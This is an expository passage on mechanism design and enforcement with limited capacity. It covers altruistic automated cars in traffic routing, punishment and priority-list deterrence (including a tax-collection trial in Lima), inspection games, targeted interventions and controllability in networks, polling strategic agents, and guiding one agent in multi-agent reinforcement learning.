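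An authority without a good model of how other drivers will respond can instead make its own cars partly altruistic. In Hill and Brown's *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, each of these cars counts the delay it causes others, multiplied by a weight between 0 (selfish) and 1 (fully altruistic). They look for a weight that works reasonably well on series-parallel networks when the authority does not know how many cars will follow this rule. With linear delays, a weight of 1 can increase the total delay by 50% if half the cars follow the rule and some routes are closed to them. If all the cars follow it, a weight of 0 can leave the total delay a third above the optimum. Their formula gives a compromise weight of about 0.29, which limits both figures to about 14%.

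### Automated cars that learn their routes

A small weight also worked best in a simulation of traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles, each with a choice of four routes. After 300 simulated days, they replaced 40% of the human drivers with automated cars that learned from experience which routes to take. To measure the delay a car caused, they reran the day without it and compared everyone else's travel times.

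| Weight on delay caused to others | Human drivers' travel time | Automated cars' travel time | All travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |

The change for human drivers is about three times the variation between repeated runs, so it is probably real. The change in total travel time is only about as large as that variation, though Psarou and colleagues report the same pattern in every repetition and in a second town. Doubling the weight to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points, but slowed the automated cars and reduced the total saving by about half a percentage point.

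In the simulation, human drivers stopped learning once the automated cars arrived and kept choosing routes with the same probabilities. The simulation therefore omits their reaction to the automated cars, the response that matters most in Stackelberg routing. In a real city, drivers would notice which roads had become faster and move there, which could either undo the improvement or spread it more evenly.

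The method also required a lot of computation, because measuring every automated car's effect took about 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues cut the number to about 2.5 million by giving the altruistic reward only to the 40% of automated cars whose choices seemed to affect traffic most. This kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

When only the most influential 10% received that reward, their trips became 0.2% longer than before the automated cars arrived, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. The owners of the altruistic cars would have good reason to want them reprogrammed. Largest Latency First creates the same problem, because it sends the directed agents to the slowest roads. In the optimum for the five computers, a job takes 8.7 on the smallest computer and 5.0 on the largest. If owners can withdraw their agents, the authority's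 share may fall below the threshold it needs to have any effect. On the roads with delays 1 and 2x, the whole benefit disappears if the share falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

A company that directs its own customers, such as a navigation service, might also care only about their travel times and not about total delay. Bonifaci and colleagues show that it has no general guarantee either, since on some networks even its customers' combined delay can exceed the optimal total for all traffic by any factor.

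### Smoothing traffic waves

Automated cars can also help other drivers without changing anyone's route. In dense traffic, drivers tend to overreact when the car ahead slows down. The drivers behind them brake harder still, and waves of stopping and starting travel backwards through the traffic. In a field experiment by Stern and colleagues (2018), more than twenty cars drove around a circular track, and such waves formed although the track had no bottleneck. The researchers then automatically controlled the speed of one car, less than 5% of the traffic, and this damped the waves. In 2022, researchers tried the idea on a motorway near Nashville, using 100 cars with automated speed control among ordinary traffic.

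The ring experiment does not show that directing 5% of drivers is enough to relieve congestion on a road network. Drivers on the track had to follow the car in front, so they could not undo the effect of the automated car's steady speed. Drivers who can choose between roads can undo the effect of directing some cars by moving into any space those cars leave. A motorway falls between these two cases. Drivers can change lanes to pass an automated car that keeps a large gap, or move into the gap, so a share that works on a single-lane ring may be too small on a motorway.

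## Punishing with limited capacity

An authority that controls some of the agents can use them to punish the others, as Brafman and Tennenholtz propose for the warehouse. The punishing robots watch for rule-breakers or receive reports of them from other robots. The designer builds the punishment permanently into the punishers' programs and makes sure other designers know about it. If breaking the rules then no longer benefits anyone, nobody breaks them and the punishers never have to act.

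### How many punishers?

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get −5 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. The social law tells everyone to cooperate.

An agent that breaks the law gets 10 instead of 2 when it meets a conforming agent, a gain of 8. A punisher defects against known deviators, so a deviator that meets one gets −5 at best, a loss of at least 7. If there are c conforming agents and p punishers, and the deviator is equally likely to meet any of them, deviating is unprofitable when 7p > 8c. Punishers must therefore make up more than 8/15 (about 53%) of the law-abiding population.

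In general, if a deviator gains g from meeting a conforming agent and loses l from meeting a punisher, the condition is p/c > g/l, so punishers must make up more than g/(g + l) of the law-abiding population. With a gain of 8 and a loss of 72, for example, just over 10% would be enough.

To find the harshest punishment, Brafman and Tennenholtz replace the punisher's payoffs with the deviator's multiplied by −1. This makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The punisher's equilibrium strategy in this game holds the deviator to the lowest payoff the punisher can guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is to defect. In other games, the punisher has to randomise. Suppose a deviator can steal tools through either of two doors, and gets 4 at an unguarded door and nothing at a guarded one. If the punisher always guards the same door, the deviator uses the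 other and gets 4 every time. Picking a door at random each time reduces the deviator's average to 2.

A different law can also reduce the number of punishers needed. In a variant of the game, mutual cooperation is worth 0 to each agent, and the total payoff is the same if only one of them cooperates. The law could require both to cooperate, or it could require one agent, chosen at random, to cooperate and the other to defect. Under the first law, either agent can gain 10 by defecting. Under the second, only the agent required to cooperate can gain by disobeying, and it gains only 5. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula, the share of punishers needed falls from two thirds to one third.

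### When violators outnumber penalties

Each of these punishers can punish every deviator it meets, so deviating with others is no safer than deviating alone. It becomes safer when the authority can impose only a fixed number of penalties. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control, Kleiman (2005) argues that more offences then mean less punishment per offence, which encourages further offences.

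Suppose 100 agents each gain 1 by violating a rule, the penalty is 4, and the authority can impose 10 penalties per period. It detects every violation and chooses at random whom to punish.

| Violators | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Net gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4 | −3 |
| 20 | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| 40 | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 12.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

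When more than 40 agents violate, violating is worthwhile and others join in until all 100 do, but when fewer than 40 violate, it isn't worthwhile and violators drop out until none are left. The same agents under the same authority can therefore end up with everyone violating or no one violating. The tipping point is the number of penalties times the size of each, divided by the gain from violating, which here is 10 × 4/1 = 40.

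The authority imposes all 10 penalties in every period when everyone violates, without deterring anyone, and imposes none when everyone complies. With 26 penalties, the tipping point would be 104, more than the number of agents, so nobody would violate and the authority would have nobody to punish. It could also return to 10 penalties once fewer than 40 agents were violating, since compliance would then sustain itself.

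A penalty above 10 would have the same effect on rational agents without increasing the number of penalties. Kleiman doubts that severity works this well on people, because many offenders are impulsive and poorly informed. He expects swift and predictable punishment to deter them better than severe punishment that comes late and almost at random.

The authority can also concentrate its existing penalties. Suppose it announces that it will punish violators from a group of 39 agents before anyone else. Even if all 39 violate, each expects a penalty of 40/39, slightly more than the gain of 1, so they comply. The authority then gives a second group of 39 priority over the remaining agents. Once that group complies too, only 22 violators are left, and random punishment is enough to deter them. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) found in simulations that concentrating penalties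 this way reduces the punishment needed to tip the system into compliance, especially if the authority issues warnings first.

### Priority lists

An authority can deter many agents with one penalty if it announces the order in which it will punish them. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish only one of them. If it chooses at random and both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. But if it announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al is certain to be punished if he violates, so he complies. Bob would then be punished as the only violator, so he complies too.

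The argument extends to any number of agents. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) prove a version for taxpayers in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*. Under random enforcement, everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria. If taxpayers know the order of priority and rule out dominated strategies step by step, the only remaining outcome is that everyone pays.

The authority can also let the agents' own actions determine the order of punishment. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2024) describes a lobby that threatens to punish policymakers in the order they come out in support of a policy. Nobody wants to be first, so the lobby can silence all of them with "a single bullet". Kapon and colleagues point to a similar method in Operation Ceasefire, a programme to reduce homicides in which police publicly gave priority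 to killings in the order they occurred. This discouraged gangs from starting the violence.

These results depend on common knowledge. Each agent must know the order and expect those ahead of it to respond rationally. With 100 agents and 10 penalties, the first ten on a strict list comply because they are certain to be punished otherwise. The next ten comply only if they expect the first ten to, and so on for ten steps of reasoning. Kapon and colleagues note that laboratory experiments suggest people rarely go beyond two or three steps. Groups of 39 need only three, but if everyone in a group violates, the expected penalty is barely above the gain. Groups of 20 raise it to twice the gain but require five steps.

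Telling agents what the others are doing may help. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2021) reports that laboratory participants reached equilibrium faster when they received individual information about other people's compliance. In theory, this information should not change the equilibrium when there are many agents.

Some agents will also violate the rule by mistake or because they cannot comply, and each can use up a penalty meant to deter someone further down the list. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl, 2023) analyses this problem for traffic fines. Prague drops well over 100,000 minor cases a year because the time limit for prosecution expires. In the paper's model, drivers can pay a small fine or risk a larger penalty, but some forget to pay. A driver far down the list will ignore the fine if enough of the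 drivers ahead are likely to forget.

If each of the 100 agents has a 5% chance of forgetting to comply, compliance under their rule depends heavily on the authority's capacity. With only one penalty available, the agent in position r faces it only if all r − 1 agents ahead comply, which has a probability of 0.95^(r−1). The first 28 agents therefore choose to comply and the other 72 do not. With 10 penalties, even the last agent has about a 97% chance of being punished for a violation, so all 100 try to comply. Sychrovsky and colleagues suggest advertising the fines so that fewer people forget, which may be cheaper than hiring more staff.

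Extra penalties do not solve the problem of unreliable detection. If the authority notices fewer than a quarter of violations, the expected penalty is below 4 × 1/4 = 1, and even the first agent on the list will violate.

A list also fails if the violators can form a binding agreement. If all 100 violate and split the 10 penalties equally, each gains 1 and loses 0.4. Sychrovsky and colleagues prove that this agreement is unstable when members can leave, because a member who escapes punishment does better by refusing to share the penalties. But if one company owns all 100 agents, it bears all the penalties, so the list gives it no reason to make any of them comply.

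The authority must also keep track of how many agents have joined in. In Jehiel and Leduc's *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (2026), a government has an incentive to delay repression as long as the threat of it deters people from joining a protest. When activists cannot see exactly how many others have joined, the government may wait longer to keep the protest's size unclear. The protest can then grow so large that the threat no longer deters anyone.

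### A test on taxpayers in Lima

In 2021, Kapon and colleagues tested prioritised enforcement in a sample of 13,432 taxpayers who had missed a payment deadline in Jesús María, a district of Lima. The district could send thousands of letters and legal writs a month but seize money from only about 400 bank accounts. It normally sent notices and writs to most late payers at about the same time, waited, and then seized money from some who still had not paid.

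The researchers assigned half of the taxpayers to a new method. Each week, the 400 highest-ranked late payers made up a top-priority group. Members received a letter threatening seizure after a deadline, which averaged six weeks. When someone paid, the district could threaten the next person on the list. Taxpayers don't need to follow long chains of reasoning under this method, because each has to respond only to a threat against themselves.

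The ranking used the score (1 − q)D/q, where D is the debt and q is the chance that the taxpayer will not pay. Someone who owes $1,000 scores $4,000 if the chance of non-payment is 20% and $1,000 if it is 50%. Between two people with equal debts, the district therefore first threatened the one more likely to pay. A failed threat uses up a seizure, but after a successful one the district can still threaten someone else.

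| | Usual method | Priority method |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers who received a notice | 4,314 | 1,573 |
| Taxpayers who received a writ | 3,620 | 1,306 |
| Taxpayers subject to seizure | 531 | 533 |
| Unpaid writs that led to seizure | 31% | over 97% |

Over five months, the priority method raised 9.2% more revenue than the usual method, with almost the same number of seizures. The gain was 7.5% on an estimate less sensitive to a few large payments. Both figures probably understate the benefit, because the priority method took less work and its staff used the spare time to help with the usual method. The district later adopted a simpler version of the priority method.

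But the taxpayers did not behave quite as the theory assumes. A legal writ increased the chance of payment about as much as a top-priority letter did, even though most unpaid writs under the usual method led to no further action. Letters telling people they were in the second group and threatening seizure within 12 weeks had little effect. Letters to the lowest group seem to have slightly reduced payment, perhaps because announcing the order reassured these taxpayers that the district had more urgent cases.

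People also took time to pay, so the district might collect more by threatening more people than it could punish. In an example from Kapon and colleagues, a city can seize money from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, it collects from 150 in the same time, and it can still punish the 20 in each batch who do not pay. In the trial, the district threatened roughly twice as many people as it could have punished, but so many paid that it used only about half of its capacity.

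The district had a relatively strong tax office and had banned tax amnesties in the previous two years, which made its threats more believable. A weaker authority has more to gain from a priority list, but may find it harder to run one.

### Inspection games

An authority that has to look for violations may also be unable to check all the time. Economists study this problem as an inspection game. Suppose an agent gains 1 by violating a rule but receives a penalty of 4 if the authority inspects. An inspection reduces the authority's payoff by 0.2 but prevents the harm from a violation, which would otherwise reduce it by 1.

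If both sides choose at the same time, neither can settle on a fixed choice. An authority that expects compliance will not inspect, but an agent that expects no inspection will violate. In equilibrium, the authority inspects with probability 0.25, which makes the agent's expected penalty equal to its gain from violating. The agent violates with probability 0.2, which makes the expected harm equal to the cost of inspecting. The authority's expected cost is 0.2.

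A heavier penalty does not reduce violations in this equilibrium. If the penalty doubles to 8, the authority inspects half as often and the agent still violates 20% of the time.

The authority does much better if it can announce its policy first and commit to it. If it promises to inspect slightly more than a quarter of the time, the agent always complies and the authority's loss falls to just over 0.05. With a penalty of 8, the loss falls to just over 0.025, so the heavier penalty now helps. But the agent must believe that the authority will keep inspecting even once the agent complies.

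An authority can announce how often it inspects without revealing when. Suppose it can make one check in two days, and the agent can violate on at most one of them. If the agent can see whether the check has happened, it can wait until the authority has used it and then violate safely. Let q be the probability that the authority checks on the first day. Violating that day gives the agent 1 − 4q on average. Waiting gives it q, because it gains 1 if the authority has already used its check, and otherwise it expects a check on the second day and complies. The authority minimizes the agent's average gain by setting q = 1/5, which makes the two options equal, but the agent still gains 0.2 on average.

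If the agent cannot see whether the check has happened, the authority can toss a coin to pick the day. Violating on either day then gives the agent an expected payoff of 1 − 4/2 = −1, so it complies. One hidden check still deters the agent over three days, because the expected penalty is 4/3. Over five days the expected penalty falls to 4/5, so the authority needs another check.

In a randomised trial that the Cato Institute (2022) describes, government agents inspected vendors who sold hake illegally during its breeding season. The researchers varied how often and how predictably the agents visited, and sent undercover shoppers to check whether vendors still sold the fish. The results supported random inspections.

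An authority can get more compliance from the same number of inspections by taking agents' past behaviour into account. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a model in which agents move between a lenient group and a strict group based on inspection results. The groups differ in how often agents are inspected and how large the fines are. An agent in the lenient group may comply even though inspections are rare, because a violation could move it to the strict group. In the laboratory, participants' compliance changed less sharply with the incentives than the model predicted.

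How much an authority should reveal also depends on the agents. Calford and DeAngelo (2022) argue in *Ambiguity and enforcement* that an authority trying to minimise crime should hide how it allocates its resources if potential offenders dislike uncertainty, and reveal it if they like uncertainty.

Hiding inspections weakens deterrence when agents doubt that the authority can carry them out. In Lukyanov's *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm does not know whether its inspector is functioning or permanently short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes a shortage seem more likely. After enough such periods, the firm breaks the rules, even though a functioning inspector would be trying as hard as possible.

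For instance, suppose a functioning inspector audits half the time, an inspector short of capacity audits 10% of the time, and the firm initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a shortage. The firm then expects an audit with probability 0.42. If violating gains it 1 and the penalty is 4, a firm that considers only the current period complies as long as this probability is above 0.25. Each period without an audit multiplies the odds of a shortage by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After four such periods, the firm thinks a shortage is 72% likely and expects an audit with probability 0.21, so it violates. A single audit would raise the expected probability of another to about 0.36 and make the firm comply again. An inspector who can keep auditing therefore benefits from letting firms see its audits, while one who can make only a single audit should hide whether it has been used.

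## Choosing where in a network to intervene

An authority with few penalties has to choose whom to threaten first, and one with a limited budget has to choose whom to pay. The best choice depends on how the agents affect one another. For example, a research subsidy for one firm may lead its partners, and then their partners, to do more research too. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) works out how an authority should spread a fixed budget over such a network.

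In their model, each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, such as how much to invest. Each unit of action earns the agent bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ, and the total cost is aᵢ²/2. The term bᵢ is the agent's own incentive to invest, gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between agents i and j, and β measures how much neighbours' actions affect this return. When its neighbours invest more, an agent also invests more if β is positive (strategic complements), as research partners might, and invests less if β is negative (strategic substitutes), as competing firms might.

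An agent stops investing when the cost of another unit, aᵢ, equals what that unit earns. In equilibrium, then,

aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ

The agent's payoff is aᵢ × aᵢ − aᵢ²/2 = aᵢ²/2, so the agents' total payoff is half the sum of their squared actions.

The authority can change each agent's own incentive before the agents act. Changing an incentive by y costs y², and the total cost must stay within the budget. Payments can produce this quadratic cost. Suppose each point in the network is a large group of people who each either act or don't. The authority pays the people closest to acting first, so each additional person costs more than the last. To do this, it has to know how close each person is to acting.

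### Amplification

Some patterns of change keep their proportions as they pass through a network. In a star network, for example, a hub might have links of strength 1 to four leaves. If the hub's incentive rises by 2 and each leaf's by 1, the changes among the hub's neighbours add up to 4, and each leaf's only neighbour has a change of 2, so adding up over neighbours doubles the pattern. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of the network, and the multiplier, here 2, is its eigenvalue λ.

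If the authority changes incentives by a pattern u with eigenvalue λ, the agents first change their actions by u. They then respond to their neighbours' changes, which adds βλu, and to the neighbours' responses, which adds (βλ)²u, and so on. The total is

u + βλu + (βλ)²u + … = u/(1 − βλ)

The sum is finite if βλ is between −1 and 1, which Galeotti and colleagues assume for every eigenvalue. Since payoffs depend on squared actions, the network multiplies the pattern's contribution to the total payoff by 1/(1 − βλ)².

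The star has two other kinds of pattern. If the hub goes up by 2 and each leaf goes down by 1, λ is −2. If some leaves go up and others go down by the same total, their effects on the hub cancel out and λ is 0. Every intervention is a mixture of the star's patterns.

| Pattern | λ | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and leaves move together | 2 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Some leaves up, others down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
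| Hub and leaves move in opposite directions | −2 | 0.69 | 1.56 |

When neighbours' actions are complements, the authority should push neighbours in the same direction, because each one's response encourages the other. When their actions are substitutes, it is better to encourage one and discourage the other. If the authority encourages both, each one's response discourages the other, which wastes part of the budget.

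How much to spend on each pattern depends on the budget and on the incentives the agents already have. Galeotti and colleagues prove that the best plan increases the amount of each pattern in the agents' incentives by a proportion α/(m − α), where α is the pattern's factor and m is a number that is larger than every factor and falls as the budget grows. With a large budget, m is close to the largest factor, so nearly all the money goes to the pattern with that factor.

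Suppose every agent in the star starts with an incentive of 1 and the budget is also 1. The formula then gives these plans, which the table compares with two simpler ones:

| | Complements (β = 0.1) | Substitutes (β = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best change for the hub | +0.62 | −0.09 |
| Best change for each leaf | +0.39 | +0.50 |
| Gain in total payoff from the best plan | 4.12 | 2.40 |
| Gain from equal increases for everyone | 4.04 | 2.14 |
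| Gain from spending everything on the hub | 2.56 | 0.82 |

Giving every agent the same increase requires no knowledge of the network and achieves 98% of the possible gain with complements and 89% with substitutes. Spending the whole budget on the best-connected agent does much worse, because cost rises faster than the size of the change. If cost rose only in proportion to the change, the best plan would target a single agent, which in this star would be the hub with complements and one of the leaves with substitutes.

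The plan for substitutes requires lowering the hub's incentive, which an authority that can only pay cannot do. Such an authority would lose very little here by leaving the hub alone and raising each leaf's incentive by 0.5, for a gain of 2.39. At a larger budget of 2.34, the best plan reduces the hub's investment to zero, and beyond that the formula gives a negative investment. Galeotti and colleagues note that if actions cannot be negative, their analysis applies only up to some budget.

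They also ask when an authority can ignore the agents' initial incentives and spend everything on the pattern with the largest factor. Let α₁ and α₂ be the two largest factors and B the sum of the squared initial incentives. This simple plan comes within a fraction ε of the best total payoff if the budget exceeds

(2B/ε) × (α₂/(α₁ − α₂))²

For the star with complements and ε = 0.1, the bound is a budget of 316. This is far more than needed, since the simple plan is already within half a percent of the best one at a budget of 1. But the bound does show which networks are difficult. If two patterns have nearly the same factor, as in a network of two loosely connected communities, the authority needs a much larger budget before the choice between them becomes clear. Galeotti and colleagues compare two small networks that look almost alike. The two lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64 in one,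 and −2.62 and −2.30 in the other. At β = −0.1 and with the same initial incentives, the bound is about 23 times higher for the second network.

### Driver nodes

Researchers who study network controllability start from a more demanding goal, which is for an outsider to be able to bring the whole network to any state they like. They ask how many nodes the outsider must act on directly to do this. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, call these driver nodes. In their model, each node's state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the states of the nodes that link to it. Driver nodes also receive a signal from the outsider.

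We can find the smallest number of driver nodes with a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node without a link from this set pointing to it must be a driver. If there are no such nodes, one driver is enough. Barabási points out that testing every possible set of drivers would take about 10³⁰ trials for 100 nodes, while a matching algorithm is fast even with a million.

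In a chain of five nodes, each linked to the next, we can choose all four links, and only the first node has to be a driver. In a star whose hub influences four leaves but not the reverse, every link starts at the hub, so we can choose only one. The hub and three of the leaves must be drivers, because the hub pushes all the leaves in fixed proportions and the outsider cannot use it to move them independently. The number of drivers is the same for almost all link strengths, which is why the theory is called structural controllability.

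In the earlier star, where influence runs both ways, we can choose one link out of the hub and one into it. The other three leaves then have to be drivers, but the hub does not. Liu and colleagues found more generally that driver nodes tend not to be well connected, and *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) says that perhaps the most striking feature of the approach is that signals mostly reach the hubs indirectly.

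With complements, however, Galeotti and colleagues' planner spends more on the hub than on any leaf. The two results are compatible because the planner wants a single good outcome, in which the leaves all move together, whereas controllability requires the outsider to be able to reach every outcome, including those in which each leaf does something different. An authority rarely needs to reach every outcome, so a network with many driver nodes is not necessarily hard to govern.

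The number of drivers needed also depends on what the nodes do when left alone. In the basic model, a node that receives no influence never changes, but real machines cool down and people lose interest. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan et al., 2012) argues that such self-dynamics change the result because they amount to a link from each node to itself. We can then choose all of these self-links, so every node has a chosen link and a single outside signal is enough. In the one-way star, for example, the outsider can control everything through the hub if the leaves return to rest at different rates. If they all return at the same rate, it still takes four drivers. A map of the links doesn't show these rates.

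### Control energy

A single driver that is enough in theory may be useless in practice. Suppose two leaves return to rest at rates of 1 and 1.01, and the outsider wants them to be 1 apart after one unit of time. The hub pushes both equally, so only the small difference in their rates can separate them, and the outsider has to push both leaves to an average of more than 100.

Engineers measure the effort needed to steer a network as control energy, the square of the signal added up over time. In a chain where each node passes on half of what it receives, moving a node ten links away by 1 takes a signal of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at the start of the chain, and an energy of about a million. At twenty links, the energy is about a trillion. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) finds the same exponential growth with distance in complex networks, where most of the energy goes to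 the few targets furthest from any driver, a node that receives the signal directly.

*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) proves that, in networks with symmetric links where disturbances die out, the energy needed for control rises exponentially with the number of nodes if the number of control nodes stays fixed. If the outsider instead controls a fixed fraction of the nodes, some networks can grow without needing more energy. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) finds that control is also feasible when the outsider drives every node directly, because the maximum energy then grows more slowly than the network.

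An authority that can act on only a few agents should not expect to dictate what distant agents do, especially if the strength of its interventions is capped. It can still aim for outcomes that the network amplifies.

### When the authority does not know the network

All of this assumes that the authority knows who influences whom. *Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games* (Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh, 2022) studies a regulator that may not know this. The agents have the same kind of payoffs as in Galeotti and colleagues' investment example, but they adjust their actions gradually, in whichever direction increases their own payoff. The regulator watches them and keeps changing their incentives. It has no budget limit, though the incentives it can set may be limited. It tries to steer the agents to the actions that maximise their total payoff, not counting what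 they receive from or pay to the regulator.

Agents miss this optimum because each ignores its effect on its neighbours. The regulator can correct this by giving each agent a subsidy equal to that effect. In the star with β = 0.1 and initial incentives of 1, the subsidy is 0.57 per unit of investment for the hub and 0.21 for each leaf. It raises the hub's investment from 1.46 to 2.14 and each leaf's from 1.15 to 1.43.

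Shakarami and colleagues prove that the agents' actions converge to the regulator's target in four cases:

| What the regulator knows | What it does | Additional conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole game | Sets the right incentives once | None |
| The network and the strength of its effects | Pays or charges agents for their current effect on neighbours | Either the limits on incentives never bind, or the network effects are weak and the limits allow the final incentives |
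| A target for every agent's action | Raises an agent's incentive while it is below target and lowers it while it is above | The permitted incentives can sustain the target |
| Only the agents' own incentives | Estimates the network's effects from the agents' behaviour | Links are symmetric, and neither actions nor incentives have limits |

All four cases also require that network effects be weak enough for the optimum to be unique, and that the permitted incentives be able to reach it. In the star, the optimum is unique only if β is below 0.25, half the limit in Galeotti and colleagues' model. In the third case, the regulator gets exactly the target it set, so if its estimate of the optimum is wrong, the agents will miss the optimum.

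In the last case, the regulator keeps a table of guesses about how much each agent affects each other agent, and uses it to predict what the agents will do and to set their incentives. When an agent does more than predicted, the regulator raises its guesses about the influences on that agent. When an agent does less, the regulator lowers them. The actions converge to the optimum even though the guesses may never become correct, because many incorrect tables give the right incentives at the optimum. A regulator can therefore succeed without learning the network, but its table may be of little use if conditions change. The proof doesn't limit how long convergence can take.

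A regulator that raises the agents' total payoff can still harm people whose losses that total leaves out. Shakarami and colleagues simulate ten competing firms, and in most of the runs the regulator may only tax them. The total payoff is the firms' combined profit and excludes customers' losses, so the regulator uses taxes to hold back output, much as a cartel would want. The run with an unknown network confirms the mathematics but does not describe a market, because three of the ten firms produce negative quantities at the optimum. This happens because the method requires that there be no limits on the firms' actions.

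### Polling strategic agents

In Shakarami and colleagues' model, agents never try to mislead the regulator, but an authority that asks agents about themselves has to expect them to try. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, study a planner that knows neither the network nor the agents' costs. It sets one public price for each activity, such as a subsidy for each field of research. Every agent faces the same prices, so the planner does not choose whom to pay, but it has to learn whose preferences should count most in setting the prices.

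Zhang and colleagues show that an agent's preference should count in proportion to the square of its centrality. Centrality here measures how much influence the agent receives from others, directly and through intermediaries, rather than how much it exerts. In a star network of five agents with equal costs and a network effect of 0.1, the hub's preference counts about 1.6 times as much as a leaf's.

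Computing all the centralities exactly takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of agents. The planner uses a method called Poll instead:

1. It picks an agent at random.
2. From there it takes two random walks through the network. Each step goes to a random agent that influences the current one, and each walk stops after a random number of steps.
3. It records how many influences each agent along the way has, which indicates how much influence reaches the first agent.
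4. The first agent and the two at the ends of the walks report how they respond to the current prices, and the planner adjusts the prices slightly.

Two walks are necessary because centrality is squared, and multiplying two independent estimates gives the correct value on average, while squaring a single estimate does not.

If agents report honestly, the expected squared error in the prices falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many rounds. The bound depends on how much the agents differ in their costs and network positions, but not directly on how many agents there are. The guarantee requires that changing prices costs the planner enough for a single best price to exist, and that agents' costs are independent of their positions.

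It also requires weak network effects, a condition that is hard to meet when a few agents have very many links. In a star with 100 leaves, the network effect must be below 0.001, although the game has a well-behaved equilibrium for effects up to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a star is the worst case.

An agent that understands the method may misreport its costs to move the price in its favour. But whether it should overstate or understate them depends on how much of its centrality comes from other agents, which it cannot tell without knowing the network. The planner exploits this by showing the agent several summaries of the walks, only one of which is genuine. Some decoys make overstating look harmful, and others understating. An agent that judges each report by its worst case then does best to stay very close to the truth.

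Zhang and colleagues prove this for agents that can only scale their costs up or down by one factor, within known limits. Agents that hope for the best case misreport in the opposite direction from agents that average over the summaries. The planner has to pay agents for honesty if they maximise their expected payoff, and audit them if some are malicious.

In simulations with 1,000 worst-case agents, the decoys made every report truthful, while nearly all agents misreported without them. But truthful reports did not always produce better prices:

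| Strength of network effects | Price error without decoys | Price error with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 8.6% | 8.9% |

Stronger network effects make the random walks a noisier guide to centrality, and at 0.05 this noise cancelled out the benefit of honesty.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Poll on a real network of 317,080 researchers linked by joint papers, with an invented funding agency and costs. Poll needed about 12,000 exchanges between researchers to close all but 0.001% of the gap between the initial and the best total payoff. The other methods that got that far needed 316 to 1,572 times as many. When the remaining gap had to be a hundred times smaller, the other methods needed only 10 to 48 times as many exchanges as Poll. Poll is therefore most useful to a planner who needs a good answer quickly and can tolerate a small error.

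### Intervening on one learning agent

These methods rely on a simple formula for how agents respond to one another. No such formula is available for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which teams of agents learn by trial and error. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests whether guiding a single agent is enough to improve such a team.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simple game in which two companies' robots share a warehouse. Each company can organise the space well or move items quickly. Both get 9 if both organise and 5 if both hurry. If they differ, the one that hurries gets 6 and the other gets 3. Both organising and both hurrying are equilibria, so the companies may get stuck at 5. If an authority gets one company to organise, the other does better by organising too, since it gets 9 instead of 6, and neither then has a reason to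 switch back.

The choices here are complements, so the other company's response reinforces the intervention. On Pigou's roads, drivers' choices are substitutes, which is why selfish drivers could undo the effect of directing some of the traffic.

The experiments use two cooperative tasks. In one, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the researchers reward one agent for approaching a particular landmark. The other is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and share a limited supply of hints. Good human teams follow conventions, such as warning a partner who holds a five, because there is only one five of each colour. The researchers penalise one player for giving a different hint when its partner unknowingly holds a five. In both tasks, an additional neural network helps the chosen agent combine its extra goal with the team's.

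The comparisons cover seven standard learning algorithms without guidance, the same reward without the additional network, the same guidance for every agent, and two earlier methods that reward all agents. Each result averages five training runs. The paper presents scores as graphs, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size:

- With guidance for one agent, teams whose members learned separately did about as well as teams that trained together, and sometimes better.
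- The reward alone taught the chosen agent the convention, but the team did worse at its main task than with the additional network.
- Guiding every agent did not noticeably improve the main task, and the agents followed the convention less closely on average than a single guided agent did.

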